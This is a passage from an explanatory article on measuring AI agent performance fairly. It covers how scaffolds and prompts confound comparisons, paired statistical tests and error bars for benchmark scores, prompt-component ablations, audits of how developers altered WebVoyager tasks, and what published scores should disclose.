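None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prompt. Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six parts: what the model observes, how the software assembles the model's context, how the loop runs, which actions are available, what the system stores, and how it checks the results. Prompt wording is only one ingredient, and SeeAct and Browser Use differ in several others. For instance, SeeAct takes screenshots that extend beyond the visible part of the page, while Browser Use captures only what is on the screen.

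A 10-point difference between the two could therefore come from the screenshots, the instructions, the available commands, the memory, a bug or some combination of these. Hardy and colleagues say their data don't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another, and claims about replacing one part of a scaffold would need even more evidence.

In one case, the prompt's wording seems to have affected the ranking of models. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess. When Kapoor and colleagues searched the records of the attempts, they found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, had found the right information but declined to answer because they weren't sure it was enough. Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% on this benchmark, while o3 scored 38.8%. A less cautious model has an advantage under that instruction even if it is no better at finding information.

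The scaffold's instructions made the problem worse because they contradicted the benchmark's. AssistantBench asks for an empty reply if the agent can't find the answer, but the scaffold told the agent to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had found nothing, and the evaluator marked the explanation as a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues did not rerun the test with different instructions, so nobody knows how much of the gap between Opus 4.1 and o3 would remain.

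Experiments that changed only the prompt have found smaller effects on how models compare. Deleting WebArena's sentence about impossible tasks widened GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 but didn't change which model was ahead. In the small tau-bench test of prompting strategies, the lead switched between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, but it was only one task in either direction.

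## How to test a prompt's effect and compare agents fairly

To isolate the effect of a prompt, researchers have to change one component, such as the sentence about impossible tasks, and keep the model version, tasks, step limit, retries and evaluator the same. Comparisons such as SeeAct against Browser-Use can't isolate that effect.

It is easy to confuse the effect of a prompt with that of a model. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), GPT-4o completed 31.4% of WebArena tasks, up from 23.5% in an earlier study with a very similar agent. The researchers suggest that a newer version of GPT-4o was better at reasoning or had seen parts of the benchmark in training. But they also changed the prompt to include all the model's earlier reasoning, so the 7.9-point gain could come from the model, the prompt or both.

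Alternating between the two prompts is safer than finishing one before starting the other, because a company can update a model without changing its name and live websites change from week to week. On self-hosted sites, researchers also have to restore the original data before testing each prompt.

### Comparing results task by task

Suppose that an agent attempts the same 200 tasks with an old prompt and a new one. The numbers in this table are invented.

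| | New prompt succeeds | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt succeeds | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Old prompt fails | 19 | 101 | 120 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The success rates are 40% and 47%. If the two sets of results came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points, and a 7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

But both prompts were tested on the same tasks. On 176 of them the outcome was the same, so those tasks don't show which prompt is better. On the other 24, only one prompt succeeded, the new one on 19 tasks and the old one on 5. If the change had no effect, each prompt would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these 24 tasks, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.7% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends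 for paired pass-or-fail results.

The two success rates alone can't provide this evidence. If the new prompt had won 57 tasks and lost 43, the rates could still have been 40% and 47%, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time by chance. Zhou and colleagues published only totals for their test of the infeasibility hint, so readers can't run McNemar's test on those results.

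Miller gives a formula that also works for partial scores and for averages over several runs:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the results on each task. In the table, r is about 0.76, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.9 points to 2.4. The 7-point gain is then 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.4. Miller also gives a clustered version for tasks that share templates.

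Testing models on the same questions doesn't make every difference between them statistically significant. *DRBENCHER* (2026) applied McNemar's test to models that had answered the same 268 questions, with a majority vote over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% correctly, Llama 4 Maverick 17.9%, and GPT-5.2 10.6%. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 was statistically significant, but its lead over Llama 4 Maverick was not.

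### Repeated runs and error bars

An agent may pass a task with one prompt and fail it with another by luck, so evaluators should run each version several times. In Miller's example, where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, running every task twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can't remove more than two-thirds of the variance, because the rest depends on which tasks are in the test. Five runs of 200 tasks are not equivalent to 1,000 tasks, so evaluators should average the runs for each task and compare those averages.

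It helps to calculate in advance the smallest effect a test could detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller in which collecting more answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If two prompts give different outcomes on 12% of WebArena tasks, as in the invented table, one run of each prompt on all 812 tasks would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points. Deleting the infeasibility hint raised GPT-4's score by 2.7 points, an effect that even a paired test of this size could easily miss.

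Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs. At that setting, a task the model would otherwise pass 60% of the time may become one it always passes, and a task it would pass 40% of the time may become one it always fails. The score then measures a different way of using the model, and it may depend more on the choice of tasks.

A temperature of 0 doesn't remove all the randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran every task five times, using a temperature of 0 wherever the model allowed it. Agents still often passed a task in one run and failed it in another. Small rounding differences on the servers that run a model can change its reply.

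The usual formula for error bars also fails when a task is run only a few times. If an agent passes all three runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent were certain to pass every time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 44% to 100%. They simulated agents using data from DigiWorld, their benchmark of 15 mobile apps. With three runs, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval came close to the intended 95%.

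For a whole benchmark, they recommend a hierarchical bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample of tasks from each app, then of versions of those tasks, then of runs, and records how much the overall score varies. When they resampled only the runs, the 95% interval contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the task versions too raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks as well raised it to 95%. Repeating the same tasks many times can therefore make a score look more precise than it is.

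Repeated runs can be scored with pass@k, which counts a task as completed if any of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This measure makes sense for writing computer programs, because a programmer can test ten versions and keep one that works. D'Oro and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable for agents that operate software, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a booking.

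They also built a program that repeats the recorded actions from a model's successful attempt at each task, without ever looking at the screen. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the program scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the model that supplied the recordings. On DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the program scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. WebArena's tasks also start from a fixed state, so a prompt that contains steps from earlier successes could score well there but help little on a changed website.

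### Switching parts of a prompt on and off

BrowserGym's default agent, GenericAgent, makes controlled tests easier because researchers can switch components of its prompt on or off, including written reasoning, past actions, screenshots, memory, self-criticism and examples. The rest of the code stays the same, including the rule for replies that the parser can't read, which gives the model four attempts to write a valid one before it fails the task.

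*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tested these switches one at a time on 125 MiniWoB tasks and the 33 WorkArena tasks, with ten variants of each task. Each cell below gives the success rate on MiniWoB, then on WorkArena. Standard errors are about 1 point for MiniWoB and 1 to 2.3 points for WorkArena.

| Change to the starting settings | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
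| None | 68.2% / 45.5% | 41.3% / 8.5% | 59.8% / 20.0% |
| No written reasoning | – | 30.2% / 6.1% | 48.6% / 8.5% |
| No list of past actions | – | 34.1% / 5.2% | 49.9% / 8.5% |
| Earlier reasoning added | 66.7% / 42.4% | 36.2% / 3.0% | – |
| Earlier reasoning removed | – | – | 52.2% / 18.8% |
| Several actions per reply allowed | 68.5% / 40.6% | 41.4% / 9.4% | 63.0% / 17.6% |
| Longer descriptions of commands | – | 39.5% / 6.4% | 55.5% / 17.6% |
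| No sample commands | – | 34.4% / 8.2% | – |
| Screen coordinates added | 72.6% / 41.2% | 40.5% / 6.1% | – |

Written reasoning had the largest effect. Without it, both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 lost about 11 points on MiniWoB, and Llama 3 lost 11.5 on WorkArena. Drouin and colleagues conclude that reasoning was crucial for all three models, but their published results don't include GPT-4o without it.

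Removing the sample commands lowered GPT-3.5's score by 6.9 points on MiniWoB and left it about the same on WorkArena, although they also list these samples among the additions that can distract weaker models. Allowing several actions per reply had no consistent effect. Llama 3 gained 3.2 points on MiniWoB, while GPT-4o lost 4.9 points on WorkArena, a drop of only about 1.6 standard errors.

The effect of a switch can depend on the benchmark as well as the model. Screen coordinates helped GPT-4o on MiniWoB, where some tasks require clicking at an exact position, but not on WorkArena. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than the particular settings.

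### Rewording the request

A new instruction might help because of what it tells the agent or because of how it is phrased. Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing by having GPT-4o write five versions of each task as a hurried user would, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. For instance, a question about the population of France's capital became a fragment ending in "latest census pls". They ran 15 models on 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that can require web browsing, files and calculations.

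The researchers divided each model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and capped the result at 1. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the reworded tau-bench tasks, but several did much worse on the reworded GAIA tasks. They suggest that a slight misreading does little harm on tau-bench because it offers only a few valid actions, while on GAIA a misreading can send the agent into a different search.

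This ratio compares only totals, so it would still be 1 if rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. The study also changed the user's request rather than the system message, and used one scaffold per benchmark. A similar test of a system message could word the same rule in five ways. If scores varied as much among those five versions as between prompts with and without the rule, the rule would have no clear benefit.

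### One standard prompt or the best prompt for each model

A comparison of models can use the same prompt for all of them or a separately tuned prompt for each. BrowserGym used one configuration for six models, with each model's earlier reasoning included in the prompt. Including that reasoning had lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 5 points on both benchmarks in the WorkArena study, while removing it had lowered Llama 3's score by 7.6 points on MiniWoB. A shared prompt can therefore unintentionally favour the model it was written for.

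Drouin and colleagues instead searched at random through combinations of switches on MiniWoB and WorkArena and picked the best combination for each model. The final tests on those two benchmarks used the same kinds of task with new details. WebArena provides the cleanest test of the chosen prompts because the researchers did not use it for tuning.

A model's score depends on the effort spent tuning its scaffold as well as on the model's ability. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that the evaluation group METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work tuning scaffolds for two models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and much less on the others. Some of a tuned model's lead in such a comparison may come from the extra tuning.

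Starace tested how much a scaffold can matter by running five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In another, the model wrote a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. To calculate the error bars, Starace resampled the same questions for all three scaffolds, which keeps the comparison paired.

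The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These figures exclude attempts interrupted by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on the same questions.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty attempts excluded, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on the scaffold about as much as the weakest. A prediction that planning first would help with tasks involving files also failed.

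The 28-point gap can't be attributed to instructions alone, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds improved Opus's odds of success over ReAct by similar amounts, so most of the gap coincides with the difference in tools.

A fair comparison could report each model's success rate with a shared prompt, to show how the models perform under identical instructions, and with a prompt tuned for that model, to show what each can do after equal tuning effort. Each model should get the same tuning budget, for example 20 prompt variants on the same development tasks, and those tasks should share no templates with the test tasks.

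### Agreeing on the tasks and the rules

Scores can also differ because developers change the benchmark. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks and compared how developers had used them.

| Agent | Tasks used | How attempts were judged | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | All 643 | People | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic judge, with people rechecking failures | 89% |
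| Skyvern 2.0 | 635, some made easier | Automatic judge | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | Unknown number removed | Not stated | 87% |

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues found that many were difficult but possible. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been about 81%. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

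Emergence WebVoyager has 535 tasks and stricter rules. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets dates relative to the day of the test so that a hotel search doesn't become harder over time. People may help only with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Developers may repeat an attempt after an outside problem such as a website outage, but not after a reasoning error or a bug in the agent. Two people judge every attempt against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

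Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, well below the 87% OpenAI had reported for it on WebVoyager. The difference doesn't show how much the old method inflated the score, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones. Some of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes the rival Agent-E, and they tested only Operator. It is still unknown whether the new rules make rankings of agents more stable.

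### What a published score should disclose

- The full prompt, including worked examples and tips for particular sites. Without it, readers may credit the model with knowledge that its developers wrote into the prompt.
- The exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs. Otherwise an update to the model can look like the benefit of a new prompt.
- The step limit, what counts as a step, and the rules for retries. An agent that gets several chances to correct its format can seem better at browsing than one that gets a single chance.
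- Every task removed or rewritten, with the reason. Leaving out 55 difficult tasks can add almost 8 points to a score.
- The evaluator's version and any human corrections. If people recheck only the failures, their corrections can only raise the score.
- The number of attempts at each task, how they were combined, and a confidence interval. Success in any of ten attempts can otherwise pass for success at the first try.
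- The amount of tuning for each model and the tasks used for it. Extra work on one model's prompt can look like a better model, and tuning on the test tasks can look like general skill.
- The result of every task in every run, with screenshots or video. Totals can make a consistent improvement look like chance, and without a record of the attempts nobody can check the evaluator's verdicts.
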